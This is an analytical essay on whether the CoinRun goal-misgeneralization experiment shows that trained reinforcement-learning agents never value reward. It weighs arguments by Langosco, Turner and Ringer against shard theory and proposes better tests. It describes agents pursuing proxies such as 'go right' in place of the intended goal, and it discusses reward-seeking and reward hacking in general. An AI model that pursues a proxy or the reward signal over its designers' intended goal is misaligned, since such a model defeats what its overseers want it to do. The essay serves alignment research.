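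| Goal misgeneralization | Takes the shortest route to the same fixed square | On a random square |
| Capability failure | Wanders at random for 50 steps, but follows the familiar route if it comes across it | On the fixed square |
| Robust success | Takes the shortest route to the intended goal | On a random square |

For the definition to work, a path produced by goal misgeneralization should have a higher $A$ than $D$ even though it misses the intended goal, and random wandering should not. The comparison of agents with devices is therefore useful mainly for telling purposeful routes from wandering. It does little to distinguish goal misgeneralization from ordinary success, because the two paths are nearly the same and differ in whether the reward is at the end.

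This checks the measure, not any trained agent. The experimenters generated the paths by rule, so they knew in advance which ones had a destination. They designed the misgeneralizing paths to resemble the behaviour of their maze agents, which ran to the corner where a piece of cheese had always been. Like that corner, every goal listed for the grid was a place, in this case one of the squares. The list contained no goal such as "go as far right as possible".

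A rough calculation shows how much this could matter for CoinRun. Suppose a path goes straight right for ten steps across open ground. A quarter of the possible devices respond to an empty square ahead, after a move to the right, by moving right again. At most ten of the roughly 400 goals make every step the only best one. These are the square at the end of the path and the squares straight beyond it. The allowance for slips is about the same for devices and goals, so the path favors a device over a goal by roughly a quarter to a fortieth, or a factor of ten. If the list had only five goals and one was "as far right as possible", the two explanations would be close to even.

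The verdict on a simple direction therefore depends heavily on which goals and devices the observer considers beforehand. Orseau and colleagues accept this, calling the probability subjective and saying that it takes into account the observer's biases and background knowledge. For CoinRun, the team did not draw up such lists, which would have had to cover reactions to whole game pictures. They counted outcomes instead, which relies on a human judgement that a run looks purposeful.

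Langosco and colleagues also write that their work "does not demonstrate or address mesa-optimization". Evan Hubinger and colleagues introduced that term in *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019) for a trained network that itself searches through possible actions or plans and rates them against an objective. A policy can be goal-directed by the definition of Langosco and colleagues without running such a search.

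Whether the CoinRun agent valued anything depends on what valuing requires. If it requires an inner objective that the agent uses to compare its options, these tests give no reason to think that the agent valued the wall, the direction, the coin or the reward signal. If valuing a goal only requires that naming the goal helps us predict the agent's behaviour, "get as far right as possible" is a reasonable candidate, and "get the coin" is a poor one.

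## How does the result become an argument that the agent never valued reward?

The experimenters showed that an agent runs right instead of fetching the coin in one game. Several people have since used this result in arguments about reward. The strongest conclusion they draw, that the agent never valued reward, goes well beyond what the experimenters claimed.

Langosco and colleagues conclude only that training a model on an objective doesn't guarantee that the model will pursue it. The CoinRun result is a counterexample, which is enough to refute such a guarantee, but it doesn't show that agents never learn to pursue the objective they're trained on.

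The paper doesn't address whether the agent wants the reward signal either. In its formal definition, an agent that misgeneralizes its goal appears to optimize a reward function $R'$ that differs from the intended one, $R$. In CoinRun, $R'$ might give a small reward for every step to the right. In these terms, the agent that runs past the coin pursues a reward function other than the one in the training program. Because "reward" here is a notation for goals, it can't express the claim that an agent pursued something other than reward.

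Langosco and colleagues argue that many patterns explain the training levels equally well, so which one the network learns depends on what the network and the training method make easy to learn. One of their maze experiments shows this without involving direction. In training, the reward was always at a yellow diagonal line. In the test, the maze contained a yellow gem and a red line, and the agent went for the gem in 89% of 102 trials, although nothing in its training had favoured colour over shape.

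### Turner's argument from the mechanics of training

Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target* goes further, without mentioning CoinRun. Turner claims that deep reinforcement learning agents "will not come to intrinsically and primarily value their reward signal". The argument starts from what an update does to a network.

Suppose a person presses a reward button whenever a robot puts trash in a can. At that moment the robot's network is presumably processing trash, cans and the movements of its own arm. The reward triggers an update that strengthens the computations that led to the trash going in. Turner asks why the robot would seize the button after learning that it causes these updates, since no earlier update strengthened computations aimed at pressing it. A robot that cares about tidying has a reason to leave the button alone, because pressing it would gradually make the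 robot care about pressing instead.

One objection is that training selects for high reward, so it should produce agents that aim at high reward. Turner replies that evolution selected for reproductive fitness and did not produce creatures that aim at fitness. He also gives a more general reply. Suppose an agent gets reward if and only if it reaches a certain goal, and the goal is the only red object around. Then training selects equally strongly for getting reward, reaching the goal, and reaching red objects.

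But this reply only establishes a tie. If selection favours reward-seekers, goal-seekers and seekers of red objects equally, it gives no reason to expect a reward-seeker and no reason to rule one out. Turner breaks the tie with a claim about where training starts. The most direct way to become a reward-seeker, he thinks, is to make some decisions because of reward already, so that updates can strengthen that kind of decision. A robot that tidies a blue room doesn't begin by tidying so that the wall will be blue, and Turner saw no better reason to expect it to begin by tidying for the sake of reward. (He has since conceded that language models may well begin with such thoughts.)

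Turner's conclusion is also more hedged than the title suggests. He writes that we can't rule out agents that strongly value reward, since some humans seem to. He expects generally intelligent agents to have "secondary, relatively weaker values around reward". The claim that trained agents don't value reward at all therefore goes further than his essay does.

### Where CoinRun comes in

Sam Ringer made the connection in *Models Don't "Get Reward"* (2022), an essay that restates part of Turner's argument. Ringer begins with the usual comparison to dog training, in which a dog learns to sit because it likes biscuits. Reinforcement learning, Ringer says, is more like asking 100 dogs to sit, breeding the ones that do and killing the others. Eventually the dogs sit on command, though none of them ever got a biscuit. In the same way, reward determines which network parameters survive, but the model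 never receives it.

Ringer then applies this to the moved coin. If training is selection, it selected equally for networks that move towards the coin and networks that always move right, so it is no surprise to end up with one of the latter. Ringer was at first confused and then alarmed by the experiment, because the agent seemed to want the coin during training and then to want to go right during the test. If training is selection, no such switch has to have happened.

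The comparison with dogs is loose because PPO adjusts a single network rather than choosing among finished ones. It can make a good jump more probable even if the character dies later in the run. A commenter under Ringer's essay raised a related problem with the word "selection". Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, doesn't pick at random from all the networks that score well. If two policies are equally good, but slightly clumsier versions of one score terribly while those of the other do all right, the first is less likely to emerge. Two policies with equal reward may therefore have very different chances of emerging, so Ringer's "equally" is true only of their scores.

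Shard theory, a research programme that grew out of Turner's essay and that he started with Quintin Pope, provides a second explicit link to CoinRun. It holds that reinforcement builds an agent out of many separate influences on its decisions, each active in certain situations. It goes further than Langosco and colleagues in holding that agents will usually diverge from reward so much that it is a mistake to think of them as maximizing it.

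The *Team Shard Status Report* describes a plan to test this in CoinRun. The team had trained an agent that played well and intended to use unfamiliar conditions to find out whether it valued only the coins, a few proxies for them, or all of the proxies. Shard theory mostly predicted that it would value all of the proxies, and the team wrote that a preference for coins alone would very nearly falsify the theory. When a reader asked whether "a few proxies" meant the kind of result Langosco and colleagues had found, a team member said yes and added that the team hadn't taken enough account of that result in its planning. By then the team was switching to text adventures played by language models, where it expected to learn more.

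A good test from the same exchange is to offer the agent several proxies at once, placed so that going to one means a detour away from another. If the agent makes the detour, it must care at least a little about the proxy it went to. Moving the coin is a weaker test, because an agent that runs right on a moved-coin level may not be giving up anything it wants.

However, the team's list of outcomes has "only the coins" in place of the reward signal, as if wanting coins meant wanting reward. By Turner's definition it doesn't, so none of the three outcomes would have identified a reward-seeker.

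### One training level

A simplified level shows why training can't distinguish these goals. The ground is flat, and the coin lies next to the wall, 100 steps to the right. The picture shows only the character's surroundings, so the coin is in view for just the last 20 steps (an invented figure). One agent always goes right. Another goes to the coin, and explores to the right if it can't see one. A third does whatever makes the program compute a 10, having somehow learned that touching the coin has this effect.

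All three agents press right 100 times. For each one, the program computes 99 rewards of 0 and then a reward of 10, so the discounted return from the start is about 9. A given critic receives the same pictures and makes the same predictions for all three, so the advantages are identical at every step. The reward gives PPO no information that could favour one agent over another.

The weights still have to change in some particular way. Consider a toy network with only two weights and a choice between going right and staying put. Its score for going right is

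$$z = w_0 + w_c\,c$$

where $c$ is 1 if a coin is in view ahead and 0 otherwise. The weight $w_0$ is a general tendency to go right, and $w_c$ is a response to the coin. The agent goes right with probability $p = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. If it goes right and the advantage is $\hat{A}$, the basic policy-gradient rule changes the weights by

$$\Delta w_0 = \eta\,\hat{A}\,(1-p) \qquad\qquad \Delta w_c = \eta\,\hat{A}\,(1-p)\,c$$

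where $\eta$ is the size of the learning step. For the first 80 steps $c$ is 0, so only the general tendency grows. Over the last 20 steps both weights grow. If both start at zero and the advantage is the same throughout, the first run strengthens the tendency to go right five times as much as the response to the coin. Later, as $p$ approaches 1, both changes shrink towards zero. The agent is already doing the right thing on every training level, so further successes teach it almost nothing about coins. If someone now puts the coin behind the character, the toy agent goes right.

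A real CoinRun network has far more than two weights, and the agent also has to learn when to jump. But the toy model illustrates a suggestion by Langosco and colleagues that networks may learn a proxy more easily if it is "denser" than the intended goal. The agent can go right at every step, but it touches the coin only once. The toy model has no weight that responds to the reward number, because that number isn't one of its inputs.

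Another commenter on Ringer's essay described the same ambiguity in terms of causes. In the game, going right leads to the coin, and the coin leads to reward. The training data fit a shorter causal chain equally well, in which going right leads directly to reward. The commenter noted that if learning favours the shorter chain, that would explain the agent's behaviour without assuming that the network contains any inner search for a goal.

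### The argument in steps

None of these writers sets out the whole argument that the agent never valued reward. Assembled from their parts, it runs as follows.

1. Training on a reward signal doesn't guarantee a policy that pursues what the signal scores.
2. The signal affects the policy only by changing its weights. The policy never receives the signal.
3. During training, pursuing anything that always accompanied reward earned as much as pursuing reward itself.
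4. When experimenters moved the coin, the agents kept going to the right-hand end and mostly made no attempt to get it.
5. So the agents had learned to pursue a correlate of reward, such as going right.
6. An agent that valued reward would have gone for the coin, because the coin was still the only source of reward.
7. So the agents never valued reward, only things that accompanied it.

Langosco and colleagues hold that training doesn't guarantee that an agent learns the intended goal. They report that CoinRun agents run past the coin when it is moved, and say that this "suggests" the agents learned a proxy. Turner argued in general terms that reward affects an agent only through the updates it produces, and that training selects equally for valuing reward and for valuing anything that always occurs with it. Ringer applied both points to CoinRun.

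The argument that the agent never valued reward depends on the unstated premise that a reward-valuing agent would have gone for the coin. This premise assumes that the agent could tell that the reward had moved with the coin. But an agent that wanted reward and had learned that reward lies to the right would also have run to the wall.

### Three conclusions of increasing strength

People who cite CoinRun may have any of three conclusions in mind. The most modest is that these agents didn't pursue the coin. The evidence for this is good, especially DeepMind's finding that agents earned nearly the same reward when they couldn't see the coin. This conclusion contradicts the assumption that an agent trained to get coins must want coins, but it isn't yet a conclusion about the reward signal.

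A stronger conclusion is that the agents pursued a correlate of reward, but going right in CoinRun might be only a habit rather than the pursuit of anything. Langosco and colleagues' keys-and-chests game provides better evidence of pursuit. The agent earned reward for opening chests, and each chest used up a key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so collecting every key made sense. In the test there were twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, which lowered its discounted return. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the keys it already had, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

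An agent that wastes time on pictures of keys seems to be pursuing keys. This makes it more plausible that reinforcement learning can produce agents that pursue a correlate of reward, though it can't show that the CoinRun agent did so. Keys were a means to reward in training, and the behaviour alone doesn't show whether the agent had come to want them for their own sake or still pursued them as a means, by a rule that no longer worked.

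The CoinRun result at most illustrates the strongest conclusion, that trained agents in general don't value reward. Turner's argument for that conclusion rests on how updates work and doesn't depend on the experiment. A commenter on the Team Shard report also objected that everyone already expects small networks to follow rough rules that worked in training, so seeing them do it is weak evidence for shard theory. The commenter suggested that if the theory is false, it will be because more capable models stop pursuing the proxies they learned early on. An agent that is merely a collection of "if a, do b" rules can't show whether that happens.

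The report's other example has a similar weakness. OpenAI had trained an agent to craft a diamond pickaxe in Minecraft, which normally requires a long series of steps, beginning with punching trees for wood. Karolis Ramanauskas gave the agent a full stack of diamonds at the start. It still punched trees and made basic tools instead of immediately crafting as many pickaxes as it could. The report treats this as evidence for theories on which the agent values the steps along the way, but it also acknowledges a confound, because the trainers had rewarded those steps too. An agent that wanted only reward might therefore also have started by punching trees.

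### Can an agent want a number it never receives?

Ringer also makes an argument that would settle the question without any experiment. According to Ringer, it should be obvious that no learned goal will be to get more reward, because "The model doesn't even see the reward!"

A commenter asked whether this was necessarily true or only probable. If the reward function is simple, and some of the networks that training could produce already optimize exactly that function, continued selection for high reward would favour them, along with networks that merely behave as if they did. The networks that optimize the function could do so without seeing the reward number.

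In reply, Ringer imagined a language model that gets reward for each letter "e" in its output and ends up trying to produce as many as possible. Ringer would still call this a letter-"e" maximizer and not a reward maximizer. The commenter saw no real difference between the two. Ringer took maximizing reward to mean wanting a high number from the program, while the commenter took it to mean wanting whatever the reward function scores. Ringer agreed that the model does optimize for reward in the commenter's sense.

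Both senses of valuing reward apply to CoinRun. An agent that valued what the reward function scores would go for coins. It could do so even though it never receives the reward number, because it can see the coins in the picture. We have to judge from the agent's behaviour whether it has this goal, and the moved-coin result is evidence that it doesn't.

Ringer's point is stronger when applied to the signal itself. The pictures that the policy receives never include the reward number, so a network with no other knowledge would have little basis for forming an idea of the number, let alone wanting it. This makes it unlikely that the CoinRun agents wanted the signal, but "obvious" is too strong for trained agents in general. People want things they never perceive, such as being well remembered after they die. An agent could likewise want a number it never receives if it had learned about it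 some other way.

The step also fits badly with Turner's definition of a reward-seeker. An agent that responded reliably enough to visible signs of reward would meet that definition, even if nothing in its network represented the numerical reward.

### The agent as a maximizer of the wrong extrapolation

A rival reading, in which the CoinRun agent is close to a reward maximizer after all, comes from *Shard Theory in Nine Theses* (2022), LawrenceC's summary and critique of the programme. LawrenceC accepts that trained agents don't always optimize reward, but argues that as they train on more kinds of tasks, fewer features will correlate with reward in all of them. Agents that pursue an imperfect correlate will then lose out to agents that pursue some representation of reward directly. In the two-weight example, this would happen only if levels where going right fails became common enough to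 make the difference.

A commenter in the same thread applied a related idea to CoinRun. Agents trained on the score of an Atari game do fairly well from starting positions they haven't met, so what they learned evidently extends beyond the training data. In CoinRun the reward is for going to the coin, which coincides with going right in training and on new levels of the same kind. The agent could therefore be maximizing a reward function that is about equal to the real one on the training levels and is a plausible extrapolation of it elsewhere. On this view the agent extended the reward function to new levels in a way the designers hadn't intended, rather than replacing reward with something else.

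This reading fits the notation of Langosco and colleagues, in which a misgeneralizing agent optimizes $R'$ instead of $R$, but it concerns only what the reward function scores. An agent that optimizes "as far right as possible" is no more trying to get the number the program outputs than one that optimizes coins, and calling its goal an extrapolated reward doesn't make it a reward-seeker in Turner's sense.

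The commenter also claimed that such agents will maximize reward in most situations far more often than an agent picked at random. This is clearly true on ordinary CoinRun levels. On moved-coin levels, the advantage depends on what the agent is compared with. Armstrong and colleagues' agent did only slightly better than their scripted player, which always went right.

A defender of Turner's view replied that the claim was weak and constrained predictions too little, and that it would be better to work out which proxies a given training process is likely to produce. The thread also quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, who had written that one should expect an agent to maximize reward on episodes that appear in training, because gradient descent selects for that. The defender answered that trained agents regularly fail to maximize reward even in training. For example, if a StarCraft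 program could earn a million points through a glitch that takes 300 precise actions, it would practically never stumble on the glitch, so no update would reinforce using it. This is a fair objection to Christiano's claim as a general rule, but it matters little for CoinRun, where well-trained agents nearly always reach the coin on ordinary levels and there is no other reward to find.

The same defender rejected the idea of agents as reward maximizers but still expected many of them to value reward a little, which the slogan "agents don't value reward" rules out. In the reply, the defender estimated a roughly 2 to 5% chance that agents end up deciding primarily on the basis of reward, or something very close to it, and about a 60% chance that they end up valuing reward for its own sake at least somewhat. These are one person's guesses about future agents, and the defender admitted being confused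 about how the matter stands even in people.

The extrapolation reading also makes behavior hard to predict, as Turner argued in a later discussion of maze agents. Countless reward functions match the real one on the training levels and differ elsewhere. One might reward reaching the bottom-left corner of any unfamiliar maze. If an agent could be pursuing any of these functions, we can explain almost anything it does by choosing a suitable one afterwards. Turner had predicted in advance that agents trained with cheese near the top-right corner would tend to go there, and would search for cheese more strongly once they arrived. Turner based this prediction on which obvious correlates the updates had reinforced.

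The extrapolation reading can't predict what an agent will do in CoinRun without an account of which extrapolations are plausible. Several goals fit the agent's behaviour in training, and the post *Reinforcement Learning Goal Misgeneralization* uses CoinRun to ask whether training contains an implicit Occam's razor that selects the simple ones. "Go right" is simpler for the network than "go to the coin", because the coin is out of view most of the time. A preference for simple goals would have predicted the run to the wall whether we call the agent's goal a correlate of reward or a mistaken extrapolation of it.

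## Could moving the coin have revealed an agent that wanted reward?

The moved-coin test separates the coin from the end of the level, but it doesn't separate reward from the coin. Cobbe and colleagues built a game in which only the coin gives reward. The test keeps that rule, so an agent that runs past the coin to the wall misses the reward too. Turner's definition of a reward-seeker depends on a choice between getting reward without doing the task and doing the task without getting reward, which no level in the experiment offers.

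An agent that valued reward but expected to find it at the end of the level would have run there instead of going for the moved coin. The argument therefore depends on a false unstated premise, that any agent that valued reward would have gone for the coin.

Langosco and colleagues discuss a related problem from inverse reinforcement learning, where a program observes behaviour and tries to infer the reward function behind it. Sometimes the behaviour is optimal under two different reward functions, and only a new situation could show which one is right. They call this "experimental unidentifiability". In the same way, the training levels don't show whether the agent pursues the coin or the end of the level, and moving the coin creates the new situation needed to tell. But neither the training levels nor the moved-coin levels can distinguish an agent that pursues the coin from one that pursues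 the reward signal.

The same limitation applies to tests for goal misgeneralization in general. An agent misgeneralizes its goal only if it scores low on the reward function it trained on, and the researchers assume that this function correctly describes what they want. These tests therefore never separate the intended goal from the reward.

### What the agent wants and what it expects

An agent's behavior depends on both what it wants and what it believes. One reader of Ringer's essay gave the example of a dog that gets a biscuit for putting its paw on the right answer to a calculus question. The possible answers, 1 to 10, are on the floor, and during training the right answer is always 6. If the trainer then asks a question with a different answer, the dog will presumably still put its paw on the 6. This would show that the dog has the wrong idea of how to get biscuits, not that it doesn't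 want them.

The commenter who described CoinRun as two causal chains called the agent's mistake "causal confusion". The true chain runs through the coin and the shorter one skips it, but both end in reward. Each chain is a belief about where reward comes from, and an agent could want reward while holding either belief. An agent that believed the shorter chain would have no use for the coin and would run past it to get its reward.

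Once the coin has moved, the longer chain predicts a reward of 10 at the coin and 0 at the wall, while the shorter chain predicts 10 at the wall. The agents behaved as if the shorter chain were true, so if they had beliefs about reward at all, the experiment is good evidence about those beliefs.

Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent may fail to recognize a coin in an unfamiliar place, which would be an error of perception. They also say that an agent's capabilities roughly correspond to understanding how the environment works, and its goals to understanding the reward function. By that definition, an agent with a false idea of what brings reward has a wrong goal. This is a legitimate use of the word "goal", and it protects their conclusion from the objection that the agent wanted reward but was mistaken about how to get it. But "wrong goal" in this sense does not mean "no desire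 for reward".

The objection does have a limit, because a reward-seeker that was merely unsure where the reward lay should have picked up the coin on its way. Suppose that the agent could reach the wall in 100 steps, or reach the coin in 40 and then the wall in 120 (these distances are invented). Let $p_c$ be the probability it assigns to finding the reward at the coin, and $p_e$ the probability of finding it at the end. If the agent discounts delay as the training program does, with $\gamma = 0.999$, the detour is worth making when

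$$p_c\,\gamma^{40} > p_e\left(\gamma^{100} - \gamma^{120}\right)$$

The left side is the expected gain from trying the coin, and the right side is the expected loss from reaching the wall 20 steps later. The detour is worth taking once $p_c$ is about 2% of $p_e$, provided that it isn't dangerous.

Running past the coin is evidence against the agent being one that wants reward, plans well and is open to either the coin or the end of the level being what brings reward. Both coincided with reward equally often in training, so a careful reasoner would have given some weight to each. The agent could still want reward if it is nearly certain that reward comes from reaching the end, or if it never considers the coin.

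### Four kinds of agent

An example with invented numbers shows how much one run past the coin should change our minds. Suppose we start by considering four kinds of agent equally likely: one that wants the coin, one that wants to reach the end of the level, one that wants reward and expects it at the coin, and one that wants reward and expects it at the end. The two kinds that aim for the coin run past it with probability 0.05, perhaps through clumsiness. The two that aim for the end run past it with probability 0.95.

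| Kind of agent | Probability before the run | Chance that it runs past the coin | Probability after the run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin | 25% | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Wants to be at the end | 25% | 0.95 | 47.5% |
| Wants reward and expects it at the coin | 25% | 0.05 | 2.5% |
| Wants reward and expects it at the end | 25% | 0.95 | 47.5% |

By Bayes' rule, we multiply each kind of agent's starting probability by the chance that it would make the run, then divide by the sum of these products, which is 0.5. The probability that the agent wants to be at the end is therefore 0.25 × 0.95 / 0.5, or 47.5%.

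After the run, the probability that the agent either wants the coin or expects reward there falls from 50% to 5%, but the probability that it wants reward stays at 50%. More runs wouldn't help. Ten of them would almost rule out the two kinds of agent that care about the coin, but the other two kinds would still be equally likely.

Someone might object that the equal starting probabilities decide the outcome, and this is partly right. Let $q$ be the share of reward-seekers that expect reward at the end, and $s$ the share of the other agents that want to be at the end. The run then changes the odds that the agent wants reward by a factor of

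$$\frac{0.05 + 0.9\,q}{0.05 + 0.9\,s}$$

In the table both shares are one half, so the factor is 1. Suppose instead that only one reward-seeker in ten would mistakenly expect reward at the end, while $s$ remains one half. Then a run past the coin lowers the probability that the agent wants reward from 50% to about 22%, or to about 9% if no reward-seeker would make that mistake. So assuming that an agent that valued reward would have gone for the coin means assuming that $q$ is close to zero.

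A good reasoner would hedge, which favours a low $q$. But whatever makes going right easy to learn as a habit should also make "reward comes from going right" easy to learn as a belief, which favours a high $q$. For example, the agent can go right at every step, while the coin is out of view for most of a level. The second consideration seems to me to matter more, because the CoinRun networks react to one picture at a time and show no sign of careful reasoning about causes. If so, the run past the coin is at best weak evidence about whether they wanted reward.

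If the agent had fetched the coin, the numbers in the table would swap places. The agent that wants the coin and the agent that wants reward and expects it at the coin would have 47.5% each, and the probability of wanting reward would again be 50%. Someone who thinks that trained agents never value reward could say that this one valued coins, which are only a correlate of reward. The agent that Armstrong and colleagues retrained on moved-coin levels does go back for coins, but that doesn't show that it wants reward either. If the claim that trained agents never value reward fits both results equally well, neither result supports it.

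### The reply that the agent never receives reward

Defenders of the argument can reply that a hidden desire for reward explains nothing extra, because a tendency to go right predicts the same runs. The standard CoinRun agent also has no memory, and its input never includes the reward. Ringer's *Models Don't "Get Reward"* makes this point about such models generally.

The reply is convincing for these agents because their action probabilities depend only on the picture. Suppose a programmer changes the reward for the coin to 0 and the reward for the wall to 10, but doesn't change the pictures or when the episode ends. Every possible run would then have exactly the same probability as before. An agent whose behaviour can't vary with reward can't reliably choose reward over anything else, unless something visible in the game indicates where the reward is.

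The reply is a good argument against a desire for reward, but it follows from the design of the network and doesn't depend on where the agent ran. It would be just as good if the agent had turned round and fetched the coin, or had died at the first saw. In the four-agent example, it is a reason to give both kinds of reward-seeker a low probability from the start. If they begin at 0.5% each, and the other two kinds at 49.5% each, the reward-seekers' combined probability is 1% both before and after the agent runs past the coin.

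The reply also casts doubt on the other half of the disputed claim, that the agents valued things that accompanied reward. A habit of pressing right and jumping over obstacles predicts nearly the same runs as a desire to get as far right as possible. If we drop every desire that adds nothing to the predictions, we may have to drop the desire to go right too.

Information about reward could reach the policy through the image-processing layers it shares with the critic, because training shapes those layers partly to predict reward. A policy might therefore steer towards scenes that look as though reward is near. In the test with the permeable end wall, Langosco and colleagues found that the policy ran straight past the place where the critic's prediction was highest. This result bears more directly on whether the agent wanted reward than the moved-coin test does, because it compares where the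 agent went with where part of its own network predicted reward. It isn't conclusive, since the policy doesn't use the critic's output and could in principle rely on some other prediction.

An agent that expected reward at the wall and got none should start looking elsewhere. In videos that Shah and colleagues picked to illustrate the failure, the agent goes to the end of the level, and the episode times out with zero reward.

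If an agent has no memory, its failure to go back for the coin isn't evidence about whether it wanted reward. The wall looks the same after five steps as after five hundred, so the agent can't discover that its expectation was wrong. The agents in the videos did have memory and could have noticed that the episode was continuing when it had always stopped before. Their failure to go back is weak evidence against the idea that they wanted reward and noticed when it didn't come. It is weak because no training episode had ever continued after a successful arrival, so they had never had a chance to learn what to do next.

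### If training missed the coin, did it also miss reward?

Another reply is that the test didn't separate reward from the coin, but didn't have to. Touching the coin triggers reward. On this view, if training failed to make touching the coin the agent's goal, it is even less likely to have made reward itself the goal.

The reply has some merit. The coin is a visible object, while the reward signal is a number that never appears in the picture. If the agent didn't learn to pursue the coin, it seems unlikely that it learned to pursue a signal it couldn't see.

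There is also evidence that agents can learn to pursue something other than the rewarded event even when their training experience would identify that event. Shah and colleagues trained agents on a 14 by 14 grid with apples, monsters and shields. An apple gave a reward of 1, and a collision with a monster gave a reward of -1. Picking up a shield earned nothing, but a shield destroyed the next monster that hit the agent. Some agents trained on episodes of only 25 steps, during which monsters were almost always present. In tests of 200 steps, these agents often destroyed all the monsters, which made shields useless, but kept collecting shields when they could have been collecting apples. They collected more shields and fewer apples than agents trained on 200-step episodes, even though their own training had rewarded them for eating apples and had never given them a positive reward for a shield.

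This supports the first half of the reply, that a trained agent may not end up pursuing the event that triggers reward. It doesn't support extending that claim to the reward itself, because apples and reward always occurred together in the experiment.

That step assumes that an agent must want the coin before it can want reward. If wanting reward always led an agent to go for the coin, evidence that it doesn't go for the coin would be evidence that it doesn't want reward, but this is the disputed premise again. An agent with a false idea of where reward comes from can want reward and have no interest in the coin.

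The reply also treats the agent's failure to learn to pursue the coin as a measure of how hard goals are to learn. But whether the agent would have learned to follow a visible sign of reward instead of going right depends on how often it would have seen the sign and how useful the sign would have been, and its failure with the coin doesn't settle either.

The toy network with two weights shows how little CoinRun could teach an agent about reward. Its weights were a general tendency to go right and a response to the coin. Suppose we print the latest reward on the screen and add a third weight, $w_m$, that responds to the printed number $m$. The learning rule would change it by

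$$\Delta w_m = \eta\,\hat{A}\,(1-p)\,m$$

where $\eta$ is again the size of the learning step, $\hat{A}$ the advantage, and $p$ the probability of going right. In CoinRun, $m$ is 0 at every step at which the agent acts. The only reward comes when it touches the coin, and then the episode is over. The weight never changes, however many levels the agent completes.

CoinRun gives reward only once, and the episode then ends, so an ordinary agent couldn't have learned to respond to its reward even with the number on the screen, unless it carried a memory from one episode to the next. In a game that gives reward many times per episode, $m$ would vary while the agent was still choosing actions, and the third weight could grow. How agents treated the coin in CoinRun gives us little basis for predicting how they would treat reward in such a game.

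### What a better test would need

A test for a reward-seeker has to let the agent find out about its reward, for instance from a score on the screen. The game has to continue after the agent gets a reward, and the agent needs some memory, so that it can connect the reward with what it did and use that connection in its next choice. It then has to choose between reward without the coin and the coin without reward.

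One could build such a test from CoinRun. Each level would contain several forks, with a coin on one branch and a gem on the other. The branches would be equally long and dangerous, and both would lead right, so a tendency to go right would favour neither. During training, coins would give a reward of 10 and gems none. On the test levels, these rewards would be swapped. At the first forks, the agent would have to try both objects to see how much reward each gave. The test would record its choices at the remaining forks.

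| Kind of agent | On a moved-coin level | At a later fork where only gems pay |
|---|---|---|
| Wants the coin | Fetches the coin | Takes the coin |
| Wants to be at the end | Runs past the coin | Takes either branch |
| Wants reward and expects it at the coin | Fetches the coin | Takes the gem |
| Wants reward and expects it at the end | Runs past the coin | Takes the gem |

The two kinds of reward-seeker behave differently on a moved-coin level because they expect different things to give reward. By the later forks, both have seen what gives reward, so they behave alike.

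Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the agent that wants the coin takes the gem with probability 0.05, the agent that wants to be at the end with probability 0.5, and both reward-seekers with probability 0.95. If we start with equal probabilities for the four agents, the probability that the agent wants reward rises from 50% to 78% if it takes the gem and falls to 6% if it takes the coin. In the test with the moved coin, that probability stayed at 50% whatever the agent did.

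The training levels would still be hard to choose. If coins have always given reward and gems never have, the agent has had no reason to learn that rewards can change, and it may keep taking coins because of an outdated belief. If the trainers often swap which object gives reward during training, the agent earns reward by following the swaps, so they will have trained the behaviour they wanted to look for. (Such an agent would still meet Turner's definition, which concerns only choices.) As a compromise, the trainers could vary the rewards for other objects, such as keys and fruit, and keep rewarding coins throughout training. The agent could then learn that rewards change without ever practising giving up coins.

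The number on the screen is itself a correlate of reward, so an agent that follows it may want a high number on the screen and not care about the number in the training program. The experimenters could make the two numbers differ, but the agent would need some other way to find out that they differ. If the agent can't inspect the program, the test can probably show only that it follows the best evidence of reward it has.

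Another way to separate belief from desire is to change what a system believes about reward and measure how its behaviour changes. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) did this with language models in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*.

### Game-playing agents that can see their reward

Some experiments on game-playing agents meet part of these requirements. *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (Atrey, Clary and Jensen, 2019) studied an agent that played Amidar, an Atari game where the player must cover a network of passages while avoiding enemies. The score is on the screen, so the agent's input includes a running record of its success. In maps of how much each part of the picture affected the network's output, the score often appeared as important as the player's character.

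This could mean that the agent had learned to connect a rising score with reward. It could also mean that the agent was using the score to track its place in the game and choose its next move, since Amidar always unfolds the same way if the player makes the same moves.

Atrey and colleagues changed the displayed score in four ways and averaged the results over 50 samples, each covering the first 1,000 steps of a game:

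- The score jumped back to 0 every 5 to 20 steps.
- It changed to a random number between 1 and 200 every 5 to 20 steps.
- It stayed at one number between 0 and 200 for the whole game.
- It started at 3,000 and fell by 1 to 20 points at every step.

All four changes affected how much reward the agent collected, usually because it died early. The two scrambled scores did clear damage, while the fixed and falling scores did much less. The agent's play therefore depended on the score in some way, but the agent never had to choose between a higher score and anything else. It couldn't stop the falling score from falling, so an agent that badly wanted a high score might have played much like one that didn't care. The experiment shows that a visible record of reward can influence a policy, but not whether the policy pursues it.

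An experiment by Shah and colleagues at DeepMind comes closer to the required test. In a three-dimensional world, an agent has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes each episode and that it doesn't know at the start. It receives a positive reward for visiting the correct next sphere and a negative one for visiting a wrong sphere. Unlike the CoinRun agents, it receives its past reward as an input.

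During training, the agent sometimes had an expert partner that visited the spheres in the right order. The agent learned to follow the partner and remember the order after the partner disappeared, so it evidently had a usable memory. For the test, the experimenters replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a wrong order.

The agent kept following the anti-expert as the negative rewards accumulated. It scored far below the 0 or 1 it would usually have earned by doing nothing or moving at random. Shah and colleagues point out that the agent could in principle have detected from its own reward input that it was visiting the wrong spheres.

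This is considerably better evidence against a desire for reward than the run past the coin, because this agent received a negative number each time it followed its partner to a wrong sphere. A CoinRun agent that expects reward at the wall gets no sign that it is wrong.

Still, the experiment could only have given evidence against the idea that the agent wanted reward. The agent was still rewarded for visiting the spheres in the correct order, just as the CoinRun agent was still rewarded for reaching the coin. If the agent had abandoned the anti-expert, it might have wanted reward, or it might have wanted to visit the spheres in the correct order and used the reward input to find that order.

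The agent's failure to switch also has other possible explanations. Every partner in training was an expert, so the agent had no chance to learn that a run of negative rewards could mean a bad partner. Training also included a separate objective for predicting where the partner was, which trained the network to keep track of the partner whether or not this helped with the spheres.

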